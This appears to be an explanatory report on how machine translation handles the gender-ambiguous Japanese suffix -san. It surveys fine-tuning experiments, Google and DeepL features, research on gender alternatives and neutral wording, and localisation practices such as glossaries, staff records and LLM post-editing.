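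On 1,914 test items, the fine-tuned model was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. In cases that invited a stereotype, it chose a neutral pronoun 93.4% of the time, up from 0.7% before fine-tuning. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in its training data. A version trained only on Indonesian reached 78.3%.

The comparison favors the fine-tuned model, which had learned the format of the items and the unusual convention of writing "one". GPT-4 had no such training, but it was slightly better at the items that required reasoning from a clue. Fine-tuning also lowered translation quality on ordinary text, where BLEU fell from 0.15 to 0.13 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and COMET fell in all six languages. Even so, the experiment shows that a few thousand examples can teach a model to distinguish the two situations, which none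 of the gender-swapping studies tried to do.

### Why balance can't settle "Mr." or "Ms."

The invented company from the earlier example has documents containing 1,000 gender-ambiguous uses of -san, 600 for men and 400 for women. It replaces a model that always writes "Mr." with one that writes "Mr." and "Ms." equally often.

| What the model writes | Women called "Mr." | Men called "Ms." | Total errors |
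|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Mr." | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| "Mr." and "Ms." equally often | about 200 | about 300 | about 500 |
| Always "-san" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balancing adds about 100 errors, and most of the people misgendered are now men. If the model writes "Ms." in a share q of cases, the expected number of errors is 400(1 − q) + 600q, or 400 + 200q. This is lowest when q = 0, so writing "Mr." for everyone produces fewer errors than any other gendered rule.

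The balanced model can still be defended as fair, because it gives everyone the same 50% chance of an error. Some people would accept 100 more errors for that, but it's hard to see why they should when keeping "-san" in the translation causes none.

A model with balanced probabilities might still not produce "Mr." and "Ms." equally often. When the two are almost equally likely, a small association with a person's occupation can decide which one the model picks. Nurses would tend to become "Ms." and engineers "Mr.", so stereotyped choices would replace the masculine default.

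Naive gender-swapping of Japanese-English training data would push "Mr." and "Ms." towards a probability of 0.5 each. A developer could take a sentence pair with "Mr. Tanaka is a doctor" and add a copy with "Ms. Tanaka is a doctor", but the Japanese would be identical in both. In the European studies, the English source changed from "his" to "her" along with the translation, which gave the model a difference to learn from.

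Where the Japanese text does indicate a person's gender, training data can reduce the total number of errors instead of shifting them between men and women. Suppose that another 1,000 uses of -san refer to 600 men and 400 women, and that the context makes each person's gender clear. A model that always writes "Mr." again makes 400 errors. If, after retraining, it used the context correctly 90% of the time for both groups, it would make 100 errors, 60 for men and 40 for women.

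A model that handles clear cases correctly may still fail on ambiguous ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested models after a different kind of correction, which changes how the model represents job names internally and uses no new sentences. Its effects on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences were independent of each other. The training set for -san and the test that follows therefore both need ambiguous and unambiguous sentences.

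### A training set for "san"

The core of such a set could be groups of sentences that differ in as little as possible:

| Case | Japanese source | English target |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | 佐藤さんは部で唯一の女性です。来週、大阪に行きます。 | Ms. Sato is the only woman in the department. She is going to Osaka next week. |
| A man | 佐藤さんは部で唯一の男性です。来週、大阪に行きます。 | Mr. Sato is the only man in the department. He is going to Osaka next week. |
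| Gender left open | 佐藤さんは部で唯一の新人です。来週、大阪に行きます。 | Sato-san is the only new recruit in the department and is going to Osaka next week. |
| A company | パナソニックさんから返事が来ました。 | Panasonic has replied. |

In the first three rows, only the word before *desu* changes: *josei* ("woman"), *dansei* ("man") or *shinjin* ("new recruit"). The third target uses neither a title nor a pronoun. Showing the model complete neutral sentences matters because *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) found that language models reliably detect when a translation should be neutral but often fail to write a neutral one. The company row is meant to keep the model from adding "Mr." to company names, as in "Mr. Panasonic".

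Each family name and occupation should appear equally often with clues that the person is a woman, clues that the person is a man, and no clue, so that neither the name nor the occupation predicts the title. The distance between the name and the clue should vary, and some examples should mention a second person of known gender, such as Sato-san's mother, while leaving Sato's own gender open. Without this variety, the model could learn to apply the gender of the nearest gendered word to everyone, as Microsoft's models seem to have done. "Sato-san's wife" should not count as proof that Sato is a man, since that would teach the model to assume that couples are always a man and a woman, as Stewart and Mihalcea found commercial translators do.

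People should write or check the pairs, because existing collections would bring the problem back. In the masculine-leaning collection that Seaborn and Kim examined, only 57% of pronouns matched across the two languages. Adding a few hundred ordinary translations would help prevent forgetting. For an LLM, the instruction given with each example should also vary. Wróblewska and Żuk wrote at least 127 versions of their translation prompts for each combination of languages. However, nobody has shown that this much variety solves the problem Scholz and colleagues found.

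The training set need not be very large. Saunders and Byrne changed a model's behaviour with 388 sentences, and Zahraei and Emami started from 1,810, so a first version with one or two thousand would be reasonable to try. The test should use clues and prompts that do not occur in the training set, and it should measure general translation quality. It should also check that the model doesn't write "Sato-san" where the client wants "Ms. Sato" and the text supports it. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) describes GeNTE, an English-Italian test set that offers a pattern for this. GeNTE separates sentences that reveal a person's gender from those that don't, and professional translators supplied neutral versions of the Italian.

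Nobody appears to have published a training set like this for -san. Zahraei and Emami's is the closest, but it covers six other languages, and they list honorifics as future work. Amazon's Japanese politeness data is for translating English into Japanese, not Japanese into English.

Even a good training set would help only people who can train the model, which excludes most people who paste text into Google Translate or DeepL. It also wouldn't help a system that translates one sentence at a time when the clue to the person's gender is in another sentence.

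## Offering alternatives and neutral wording

Users of a public translator can't retrain it, but its developer can change what it shows them without making it better at guessing gender. When the source is gender-ambiguous, the software can show two versions, use wording that suits anyone, or prompt the user to specify the person's gender.

### Google's paired translations

In December 2018, Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations of some text that doesn't specify gender. The feature covered translations of single English words into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and of phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) explains how the Turkish part worked.

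The software first had to recognise gender-neutral sentences. Looking for the Turkish pronoun *o* ("he" or "she") wasn't enough, because Turkish speakers can leave it out, much as Japanese speakers leave out subjects. *Biliyor mu?* has no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained a classifier on thousands of sentences that people had labelled as gender-neutral or not. The company estimated that about 10% of the Turkish text users entered was ambiguous.

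For those sentences, the translation model produced a feminine and a masculine version, each in response to a tag specifying the gender. A last step compared the two. If they differed in anything except gender, the user saw only the ordinary single translation.

That check was the weak point, because the model had learned feminine and masculine translations from different training sentences, so the two versions often differed in other words as well. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that the method failed to show both versions for up to 40% of the eligible text. Each new source language also needed its own classifier, which took a lot of data to build.

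The 2020 replacement translates once and then edits the result:

1. The ordinary model translates *O bir doktor* as "He is a doctor."
2. The software checks whether a neutral source has produced a gendered translation. Here it has, because *o* doesn't mean "he" in particular.
3. A small second model, the rewriter, changes the English to "She is a doctor."
4. Another check confirms that only the gender has changed.
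5. The user sees both versions.

Google made millions of sentence pairs to train the rewriter by swapping the pronouns in ordinary English text. When a swap had two possible results, a language model picked the more natural sentence. For example, "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her umbrella".

Johnson reports that the rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time, and that when Google showed paired translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time. He also found that, compared with Google's original system, the 2020 system added a gender that the source didn't specify at least 90% less often when translating Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. For Turkish, the reduction was 95%, up from 60% with the 2018 method.

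The method would need some changes for Japanese. If Google translates a Finnish pronoun as "he", the software added the gender, because Finnish has no separate word for "he". A Japanese sentence may contain *kare* ("he") or *kanojo* ("she"), so the software would have to check the source for these words. Johnson also mentions only pronouns when describing the training data. A rewriter trained only on pronouns could turn "Mr. Tanaka said he was busy" into "Mr. Tanaka said she was busy".

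### What Google offers for Japanese

Neither announcement included Japanese, and it is unclear from Google's later pages whether the feature now covers it. According to Google's help page as of June 2026, the feature gives paired translations of single words in "several languages" and of short phrases and sentences in fewer, but the page doesn't list the languages. The feature also doesn't work with all Google Translate options. The versions appear in alphabetical order by label, so in English the feminine one comes first. This order is sensible because putting the more common form first would bring back a little of the masculine default.

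The May 2024 screenshots in *The gender of Japanese doctors* show Google offering both pronouns for only some of the Japanese sentences.

In late 2025, Google began using its Gemini model to translate between English and nearly 20 languages, including Japanese, for users in the United States and India. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) announced alternative translations in the app, with an "understand" button that explains them and an "ask" button for follow-up questions. By April, Google described these buttons as a way to add context and receive alternatives. A user could presumably explain that Tanaka is a woman and get "Ms. Tanaka". But Google presents the buttons as help with idioms and tone, not gender, and a user has to suspect a problem before pressing one.

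### What DeepL offers

DeepL's Clarify feature, launched on March 4, 2025, looks for ambiguous places in a text and asks the user what they meant (DeepL, 2025). *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* gives the example of translating "lawyer" into German, where the user can choose a word for a man, a word for a woman, or a term that doesn't specify gender. Google's pairs don't include that third option.

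DeepL's Clarify doesn't yet help with -san. At launch it was for paying subscribers and covered only English and German, with more languages promised. Its product page, *Clarify*, still listed only those two in May 2026. DeepL's feature list has no separate tool for gender.

DeepL customers can write their own style rules in free text for both English and Japanese, with up to 200 in one list. Programmers who connect their own software to DeepL can send up to ten instructions with each request, each at most 300 characters long. DeepL's *Learn how to create effective custom instructions* rejects "Handle gender appropriately" as too vague and recommends asking for gender-neutral role titles where the target language has them. It also advises users to state what the translation should do, not what it should avoid. "Translate -san after a person's name as '-san'" would therefore be a better rule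 than "Don't write 'Mr.'"

DeepL applies these instructions passage by passage, not to the finished document. That suits a rule about a suffix, which needs only the name in front of it, but is much less suitable for a rule like "use 'Ms.' if the document shows that the person is a woman", because the evidence may be two pages away. No figures appear to have been published on how reliably DeepL follows either kind of rule.

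### Two people, four versions

Google's method gives the whole sentence one gender, which isn't enough when a sentence mentions two people. Take this one:

田中さんは佐藤さんに、明日電話すると言いました。
*Tanaka-san wa Satō-san ni, ashita denwa suru to iimashita.*

The natural reading is that Tanaka told Sato to expect a call from Tanaka tomorrow. If the translator must use "Mr." or "Ms." for each of them, there are four possible versions. With n people, there are 2ⁿ, so the minutes of a meeting with ten people of unknown gender would have 1,024 versions. Adding a neutral option for each person raises the number to 3ⁿ, which is 59,049 for the same meeting.

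Nobody could use a list like that. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, found a compact way to represent it. Their model, developed at Apple, writes one translation with the choices built in. Applied to the example, it would look like this:

(Mr. / Ms.) Tanaka told (Mr. / Ms.) Sato that (he / she) would call tomorrow.

Three independent choices would allow eight sentences, but half would be wrong because they would call Tanaka "Mr." and then "she", or "Ms." and then "he". The model therefore also links each choice to a person in the source. Tanaka's title and the pronoun both link to Tanaka and change together, which leaves the four valid versions. A user makes one decision per person, so for the minutes they make ten decisions instead of choosing from a list of 1,024 texts.

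The model learns these links through an addition to the usual training penalty:

L = L_cross-ent − (λ/k) ∑ log P(m_i, a_i)

L_cross-ent is the ordinary cross-entropy, k is the number of choices in the translation, and λ sets the weight of the links. P(m_i, a_i) is the attention from one part of the network to the correct person, a_i, as it produces the i-th choice at position m_i. The penalty falls as that attention rises.

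Garg and colleagues tested translation from English into six European languages, measuring whether the model offered alternatives only where the sentence left gender open. For Spanish, 94% of the sentences that received alternatives needed them, and the model offered alternatives for 92% of all the sentences that needed them. Russian had the lowest scores, at 81% and 77%. General translation quality stayed the same in German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points in the other four languages.

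The wording of the choices matched the test's less often, in between 38% and 62% of cases. Many of the mismatches are probably harmless, because a correct translation that uses a different noun also counts as one. When the team's own software added choices to existing human translations, which kept the other words the same, at least 79% matched.

Garg and colleagues list Japanese as future work. Dropped subjects would be one difficulty. In the sentence about the phone call, "he / she" can link to Tanaka, but *Ashita kimasu* ("tomorrow come") contains no name, so a system that receives one sentence at a time would have nothing to link the pronoun to. Garg and colleagues' annotators also ignored the usual gender of given names, so a Japanese system built the same way would offer "Mr. Hanako" as an option, even though Hanako is usually a woman's name. That would look silly, but the user could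 decline it.

### Rewriting English three ways

*GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) covers translation into English, the direction in which the -san problem arises, and includes neutral wording. The Microsoft team collected about 1,250 to 1,850 sentences in each of Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, with feminine, masculine and, where possible, neutral English versions. They then had GPT-4 turn one version into the others and counted a rewrite as correct only if it exactly matched the human one.

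GPT-4 was right 92% to 99% of the time when pronouns were the only gendered words, and 34% to 86% of the time when there were also nouns such as "sister" or "uncle". With these nouns, the task required distinguishing gendered words that came from the source from those the translator had added. For example, Turkish *kardeş* means a sibling of either gender, so "sister" adds a gender and should be rewritten, but *kız kardeş* means "sister", so the word should stay. In the Turkish sentences with such nouns, the most common mistake was leaving a noun unchanged when it should have been rewritten.

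"Mr." resembles those nouns more than it resembles "he", and titles did cause errors. The lowest score, 34%, was for a group of Finnish sentences, many of them from the European Parliament. GPT-4 often wrote "Ms. Müller" where the human version had "Mrs. Müller", or "Mrs. President" for "Madam President". "Mrs. President" is wrong, but part of the low score comes from strict marking of "Ms.". For Tanaka-san, "Ms." would be better than "Mrs.", since -san doesn't indicate marital status.

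GPT-4 also neutralised too much. When the source specified a man with something under his coat, it wrote "their coat". It left Persian sentences that needed no change alone only about half the time, compared with 80% to 89% for the other languages.

Changing pronouns alone doesn't require a large model. In *They, Them, Theirs* (2021), Sun, Webster and colleagues trained a model to rewrite English with the singular "they", and it got fewer than 1% of the words wrong. When Rarrick and colleagues ran a rule-based version of that system on their Turkish pronoun sentences, 96% of the results were exactly right. Replacing "he" with "they" is therefore close to solved, but deciding when to do it is harder.

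### LLMs given a plain request

Some LLMs offer alternatives without a dedicated feature for it. *Towards Equitable Translation*, a March 2025 study by Ngo, Li and Sakaguchi from Tohoku University, tested ten LLMs on sentences such as "I am Ukrainian", one for each of the 193 members of the United Nations. The prompt asked only for a translation into German, French, Italian or Spanish. Most of the translations have a feminine and a masculine form, and the researchers scored each form separately, so a model could get credit for giving both.

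| Model | Masculine form correct | Feminine form correct | Both forms, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.6% | 29.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.8% | 35.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 74.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.2% | 75.9% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1% | 81.9% | 71.0% |

The last column is worked out from the other two and isn't in the paper. Two shares that add up to more than 100% must overlap. GPT-4 almost never gave a feminine form, while GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, gave both forms for at least three in five sentences. The study can't show whether the change came from the training text, the instruction tuning or a deliberate correction. All the models in the table are now old.

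For the sentence about Djibouti, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote *Soy de Yibuti* ("I'm from Djibouti"), which is good Spanish and suits anyone. It earned no credit because it matched neither of the expected forms, *yibutiano* and *yibutiana*. A model that always avoided gender this way would have scored zero on both.

"I am Ukrainian" is also an easier case for the user than Tanaka-san, because people translating a sentence about themselves know which form to pick. Someone reading an email about Tanaka may not know, and will then learn from the two versions only that the gender is unknown. Ngo and colleagues propose Japanese as a source language for later experiments.

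### Prompts for neutral wording

A user can also instruct an LLM to avoid gender. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* tested this with 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each of Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half of the English sentences specified gender. The prompt contained rules, advice on neutral wording and four worked examples. Five open models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and translate it.

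The models were better at the labels than at the translations, and the larger ones made better use of the guidance. The translations are difficult partly because translators have to invent neutral wording in Italian. *I pensionati* ("the pensioners") is masculine, so a translator has to think of something like *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"). When three professionals neutralised the same Spanish, German or Greek sentence, their versions were identical in at most 15% of cases, so a model has no standard solution to copy.

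Translating 田中さん neutrally into English takes much less invention than finding a neutral Italian word for "pensioners", because the model only has to keep the "-san" already in the source. A prompt asking for neutral wording should therefore work better for "-san", though nobody seems to have published a test.

The wording of the prompt may matter too. *FairTranslate* (2025), a set of English sentences with French translations, compares two prompt styles. One tells the model that it is free of gender bias and friendly to LGBTQA+ people. The other is more concrete and lists French forms to use on request, such as the neutral pronoun *iel*. However, *FairTranslate* relies on general quality scores such as COMET, which *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* criticises because they can favour masculine forms.

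For Japanese business text, a prompt in the second style might tell the model to keep "-san" after personal names, drop it after company names, and repeat the name or use "they" unless the text shows the person's gender. A company that has fine-tuned its own model should test the prompt before using it, because fine-tuning made models much worse at following gender instructions in the experiments by Scholz and colleagues.

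### "Tanaka-san", "Tanaka", "Mx. Tanaka" and "they"

The instruction to be neutral still leaves a choice of words, and each has a cost.

| Form | Politeness | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka-san | Survives if the reader knows the suffix | Readers new to Japanese; people without Japanese names |
| Tanaka | Lost | Letters, and anything said to Tanaka directly |
| Mx. Tanaka | Survives | Readers who don't know the title, or who take it as a statement about Tanaka's identity |
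| Yuki Tanaka | Neither polite nor rude | Texts that give only the family name |

Keeping "-san", as in "Tanaka-san", is the best default for Japanese people in business text. It works less well for foreigners, though Japanese writers add the suffix to their names too. スミスさん (*Sumisu-san*) in an email would become "Smith-san", which sounds odd if Smith is an accountant in Chicago. The full name is better in that case, if anyone knows it.

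The name without a title is natural in a news report, where English drops titles. In a letter, a neutral title is better, since "Dear Tanaka" sounds condescending. "Mx." can replace "Mr." and avoids guessing gender, but a translator who uses it for everyone unintentionally hints that each person is nonbinary.

None of these forms supplies a pronoun. "They" works for one person in a clear context, but less well for two. In "Tanaka-san told Sato-san that they would call tomorrow", "they" could mean Tanaka, both of them, or somebody else. An example in *GATE X-E*, "They gave them their umbrella", is even less clear. A translator can often avoid the pronoun by changing the verb, as in "Tanaka-san promised to call Sato-san tomorrow". "Promised" is slightly stronger than the Japanese *iimashita*, "said", but most readers would prefer that small change to not knowing who will call.

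There are also reasonable objections to neutral wording. If a woman signs her English emails "Ms. Tanaka", a translation that keeps calling her "they" ignores how she identifies herself. Lauscher and colleagues' survey found no single form that everyone wanted. A list of managers in which every name ends in "-san" also doesn't show which of them are women, so a reader who pictures managers as men may continue to do so.

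These objections apply mainly when somebody knows the person's gender or preference. If the text calls Tanaka a mother of two, the translation should use "she", though it can keep "Tanaka-san". If nobody knows, choosing "Ms." to make women more visible would be as much a guess as "Mr."

### Asking the user

Fairslator, a tool launched in 2022, is based on the argument that better AI can't solve this problem. Fairslator's *10 things you should know about gender bias in machine translation* points out that no system, however clever, can work out the gender if the input contains no clue. A human translator would ask someone, so Fairslator detects the ambiguity, asks the user which gender they mean, and changes the translation to match. It began with English into German and Czech, then added Irish and French, but not Japanese.

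Fairslator's developer claims it gives users a better experience than Google's paired translations, because someone who can't read Czech can still answer a question in English. That seems right. The developer also says its accuracy appeared comparable to Google's on simple sentences and better on complex ones, but acknowledges not having done a full evaluation.

Questions take time, and too many will annoy people. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* reports that early prototypes took 20 seconds to produce their questions, while the released version takes about two. Clarify also groups its questions, so that it doesn't ask again each time a long document mentions the same lawyer. For -san, the software should ask once per person. A report that mentions 40 people 1,000 times would then need at most 40 questions, and fewer if the software skipped everyone whose gender is clear from the text.

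The larger difficulty is that the user may not know the answer. A Japanese employee translating their own email about Tanaka can answer at once. An American pasting in an email they received in Japanese usually can't, and may pick "Mr." just to dismiss the question. A good question would therefore include "I don't know" as an answer, and choosing it would produce "Tanaka-san".

Translation software often has nobody to ask about the right title. X translates posts before the reader has pressed anything, and a company may run thousands of documents through a translator overnight. The software still needs a default in these cases, and also when a user ignores its question. If the default is the most likely title, the software will go back to writing "Mr."

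## Glossaries, records and review in localisation work

A company that translates its own email can often find out Tanaka's preferred title by asking a colleague or checking a staff directory, which a public translation service can't do. Neither step requires retraining a model. Such checks are part of localisation, the work of adapting text to a language and market through style guides, glossaries (lists of required translations), translation and review.

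### An email from the Tokyo office

In this invented example, Suzuki in Tokyo writes to Pat Smith, who works for the same company in Chicago.

| Japanese | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| スミスさん | *Sumisu-san* | Smith-san |
| お疲れさまです。鈴木です。 | *Otsukaresama desu. Suzuki desu.* | A greeting between colleagues; this is Suzuki |
| 青木商事さんの見積もりの件で、田中さんから質問をたくさんもらいました。 | *Aoki Shōji-san no mitsumori no ken de, Tanaka-san kara shitsumon o takusan moraimashita.* | I've had a lot of questions from Tanaka-san about the quotation from Aoki Trading |
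| 来週はお母さんの入院で休むそうです。 | *Raishū wa okāsan no nyūin de yasumu sō desu.* | Apparently (no subject) will be off next week because (whose?) mother is going into hospital |
| 皆さんによろしくお伝えください。 | *Minasan ni yoroshiku otsutae kudasai.* | Please give my regards to everyone |

Tanaka is a woman in the Osaka office, and Aoki Trading is a supplier. Suppose the software writes: "I received a lot of questions from Mr. Tanaka about Mr. Aoki's quotation. He will be off next week because his mother is going into hospital." The English is fluent but contains four mistakes: "Mr." twice, "he" and "his".

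### Clarifying the source

The easiest improvement is for Suzuki to start the fourth line with 田中さんは (*Tanaka-san wa*, "as for Tanaka-san") before translation. This gives the sentence a subject, which rules out a translation such as "I will be off next week" and lets the English repeat the name instead of using "he". It doesn't reveal Tanaka's gender, and "his mother" may well remain in the translation, because the Japanese still doesn't state whose mother it is.

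Mirai Translate's *Translation Tips* (2022), a guide from a Japanese maker of translation software, gives similar advice for English. The software mistranslated "It fell to a depth of a meter", a sentence about snow in London, but translated it correctly when the sentence began with "Snow". Mirai admits that the clearer version isn't natural English. A Japanese email that repeats 田中さん in every sentence would also sound odd, so the advice suits notices and reports better than daily correspondence.

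Mirai's software treated each line break as the end of a sentence, but people often add line breaks to make an email look tidy. In one of the company's examples, an English sentence spread over three lines came out as three Japanese fragments. A break after 田中さん could separate the name from the rest of its sentence.

### Adding titles from records

The staff directory can supply the information missing from the email if each entry holds the person's name in Japanese characters, its reading, and their chosen English form of address, such as "Ms. Tanaka" or just "Pat". The reading is useful because many names have more than one. Mirai's software read the surname 東海林 as "Tokairin" when it should have been "Shoji". Tanaka is a very common surname, so the company should look people up by email address or staff number.

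Earlier correspondence is a poor substitute for a record of people's titles, because translation into Japanese can remove them. Unbabel, a translation company, tells the editors who correct its Japanese translations to render "Mr. Tanaka" as "Tanaka" with the suffix 様 (*-sama*). This is good Japanese, but it drops the "Mr." If Smith writes about "Ms. Tanaka" and Suzuki answers in Japanese, the answer will not contain the "Ms.", and software translating it into English will again have to choose a title without that information.

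The company must then supply the fact to the machine translator. DeepL's *How to Use the Context Parameter Effectively* describes one way for programmers to do this, by sending extra text that DeepL uses as context but doesn't translate. In its example, DeepL translates an English sentence about a teacher using the masculine German *Lehrer*, but uses the feminine *Lehrerin* when the sentence "She did not want to tidy up herself" is sent as context. For Suzuki's email, the company could send 田中さんは女性です ("Tanaka-san is a woman").

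DeepL warns that this field is for content, not commands, so "Always write 'Ms. Tanaka'" doesn't belong there. The same context applies to every text in a request, so a note about Tanaka might affect the pronoun for someone else. DeepL's example is a single sentence translated from English into German, so a company would need to test the method on its own Japanese email before relying on it.

### Privacy and guesses from names

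A list of people's titles is personal data. "Ms." reveals a person's gender, and "Mx." may reveal something the person has told only a few colleagues. It's better to ask people how they want English texts to address them than to ask for their gender. They should be able to leave the answer blank, in which case the translation should keep "san", as in "Tanaka-san".

DeepL says it stores free users' glossary entries in their browsers and paying customers' entries in their DeepL accounts. A paying company that uploads its whole directory as a glossary therefore gives an outside firm the names and titles of all its staff, when this email needed only Tanaka's and Smith's. It could instead replace names with codes before sending the text and restore them afterwards, but the translator would then lose any help the names provide. The most sensitive information in Suzuki's email is probably the news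 about Tanaka's mother, and changing how the company handles its directory would not protect that.

Filling in missing titles by guessing gender from given names would introduce errors into the company's records. Suppose that 2,000 people have no title on file and the guesses are right for 95% of them. The other 100 would get the wrong title in every document until someone noticed. An editor would have less reason to question these titles than ones the translation software had made up, because they would come from the company's own records. Unisex names such as Kaoru would account for many of the mistakes.

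### Why "さん becomes -san" fails

A glossary looks like the obvious way to get rid of "Mr.", and the shortest possible entry would be さん → "-san". Suzuki's email contains those two characters six times, but only twice after a person's name. If software replaced them wherever they occurred, the results might look like this:

| Japanese | Correct English | Result of the blunt rule |
|---|---|---|
| スミスさん | Pat | Smith-san |
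| 青木商事さん | Aoki Trading | Aoki Trading-san |
| 田中さん | Tanaka-san | Tanaka-san |
| たくさん | a lot | taku-san |
| お母さん | mother | mother-san |
| 皆さん | everyone | everyone-san |

The rule gets one of the six right, or two if Smith doesn't mind the suffix. In *takusan* the characters are the end of an ordinary word, not a suffix. A corresponding rule for さま (*-sama*) would damage the greeting *otsukaresama*. Only a fifth of the uses of -san in the national language institute's recordings followed a person's name, so the email is not an extreme case.

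Checking tools for translators have the same problem. A translation vendor warns on its site, science.co.jp, that if a glossary has an entry for 分 ("minute"), the tool also flags the words for "analysis", "quantity" and "adequate", which all contain that character.

### How translation software applies a glossary

Commercial translation software may avoid some of these mistakes because it doesn't simply search for characters. Mirai's software divides the Japanese into words before it looks for glossary entries. If it treats たくさん as one word, an entry for さん won't change it. The entry could still affect the words for "mother" and "everyone", because a program could reasonably split off the suffix in either.

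Mirai then replaces each match with a placeholder, translates the sentence, and puts the required translation where the placeholder was. The model's input therefore lacks the original word. In an English example, the company put "piano" in the glossary, and the software no longer chose the Japanese verb for playing an instrument. An entry for さん would similarly leave the model with a name followed by a placeholder it can't interpret. Mirai advises against entries for common nouns but recommends them for names, since its models treat the placeholder much like a name. 田中さん is therefore a better entry than さん. An entry for 田中 alone would leave the suffix in place, and the model could still add "Mr."

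DeepL adapts glossary entries to the grammar of the target language, which the company distinguishes from "search and replace". According to DeepL's *Managing Glossaries*, the user must specify the source language, and a dictionary can't contain the same source phrase twice. A dictionary therefore can't map 田中さん to "Ms. Tanaka" for one employee and "Mr. Tanaka" for another. "Tanaka-san" works for both, which is another reason to prefer it as the standard entry.

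Each DeepL dictionary also works in only one direction, and a company shouldn't just reverse it for replies. Under Unbabel's guide, editors leave さん off the names of people on the writer's own side. An entry that turned "Tanaka-san" into 田中さん would suit an email to Suzuki but not one to a customer, in which Tanaka's colleagues should write just 田中.

According to *Creating and using glossaries (Advanced)*, Google Cloud's glossaries accept single words and short phrases. A glossary file can label each term's part of speech, but the software ignores the label, so marking さん as a suffix would have no effect. Google also ignores entries for certain very common words, called stopwords. In *Short glossary terms not respected in the Translation API*, on Google's user forum, dnoji complained that the entry "IT" had no effect in translation from English into Spanish. Someone replied that "it" is a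 stopword. Checking Google's stopword list before adding さん would show whether the entry would be ignored for the same reason.

Google's own sample output shows that a glossary can introduce grammatical errors. Google translates "You've shared unsolicited email with me" into Russian with and without a glossary. The Russian for "with me" is correct without the glossary, but becomes *so ya*, roughly "with I", when the glossary is applied. Google now offers a "contextual" option that takes the surrounding text into account, but only with its LLM-based translator. In the ordinary mode, Google returns the translation before and after it applies the glossary, so a company can see what the glossary changed. The contextual option returns only the final version.

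### The "he" that no glossary can reach

If the glossary contains whole phrases (田中さん → "Tanaka-san", 青木商事さん → "Aoki Trading"), the email might read, "I received a lot of questions from Tanaka-san about Aoki Trading's quotation. He will be off next week because his mother is going into hospital."

The glossary corrects both titles but leaves both pronouns wrong. It works by finding words in the source, and the fourth line of the Japanese has no word for "he" or "his", so even an entry for 彼 (*kare*, "he") wouldn't help. The corrected translation may mislead readers more than the uncorrected one did, because someone who sees "Tanaka-san" could easily assume that the writer chose "he" just as carefully.

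Only something that affects the whole sentence can fix this, such as the extra context, a clearer source or an instruction. Under Unbabel's guide, editors working from English into Japanese should replace "she" with the woman's name and さん or 様 if they know the name. For translation into English, the staff record provides an exception to the earlier advice to repeat the name or use "they".

DeepL applies its plain-language rules alongside glossaries and context, and can extract them from a company's existing style guide, according to a DeepL help page. The translator may still not follow them. All active rules apply at once, with no order of priority, and DeepL cautions that a broad rule can outweigh a specific one. "Use a relaxed American tone" might well weaken a rule about keeping "-san", so DeepL sensibly advises adding rules one at a time and testing each.

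A general-purpose LLM can take the whole email, the style rules and Tanaka's record in one prompt, which gives it the information it needs to write "Tanaka-san", "she" and "her mother" consistently. No published test appears to show how often LLMs do this when translating Japanese email.

### Automatic checks

A simple program can catch many of the remaining errors without understanding either language. It lists every "Mr.", "Ms.", "he", "she", "his" and "her" in the English, then checks whether the staff record or a Japanese word such as 彼女 (*kanojo*, "she") supports each one. In the last version of Suzuki's email, it would flag "he" and "his" because the record lists Tanaka as "Ms." If there were no record, it would flag them as guesses.

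False alarms are unavoidable. If Suzuki had also mentioned Tanaka's father, the program might flag a correct "he" because the record lists Tanaka as "Ms." It could also miss errors when a text mentions both Tanaka and a man called Sato, because a word search can't determine which of them "he" refers to. The check is still worthwhile because it shows an editor where to look. Unbabel gives its editors a comparable tool, which flags possible grammar, spelling and style problems as they work.

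### Post-editing by an LLM

A company could also have a second model correct the first one's output. *Implementing Gender-Inclusivity in MT Output using Automatic Post-Editing with LLMs* (Nunziatini and Diego, 2024) reports the main measured trial of this, from the translation company Welocalize. The trial used DeepL to translate a technology client's texts from English into Spanish. Two linguists checked 200 randomly chosen segments (usually a sentence each) and found gender errors in 140, mostly masculine words for people such as customers, managers and developers.

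GPT-4 and PaLM2, an LLM from Google, then revised the translations. The prompt contained ten guidelines based on inclusive-writing guides from Welocalize and the client. The linguists judged how many of the 140 faulty segments each model had repaired:

| Model and language of the prompt | All errors fixed | Some fixed | None fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4, Spanish | 74% | 14% | 12% |
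| PaLM2, English | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| PaLM2, Spanish | 49% | 36% | 15% |

With its better prompt, GPT-4 left about 29 of the 140 segments with at least one error. That's a large improvement, but an editor doesn't know in advance which segments still have errors, and so must read all 200.

The models also introduced new problems. Some segments switched from a formal to an informal tone, against the client's style guide. PaLM2 wrote *les desarrolladores* ("the developers"), with a newly coined neutral article, despite guidelines to avoid it. In a separate step, where the models could correct any mistake in accuracy or fluency, they translated "whitepaper" in several ways, although DeepL had been consistent. GPT-4 often put the word "Reviewed" in front of its answer. Nunziatini and Diego did not measure time or cost, and they conclude that they can't say whether the method reduces an editor's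 total work.

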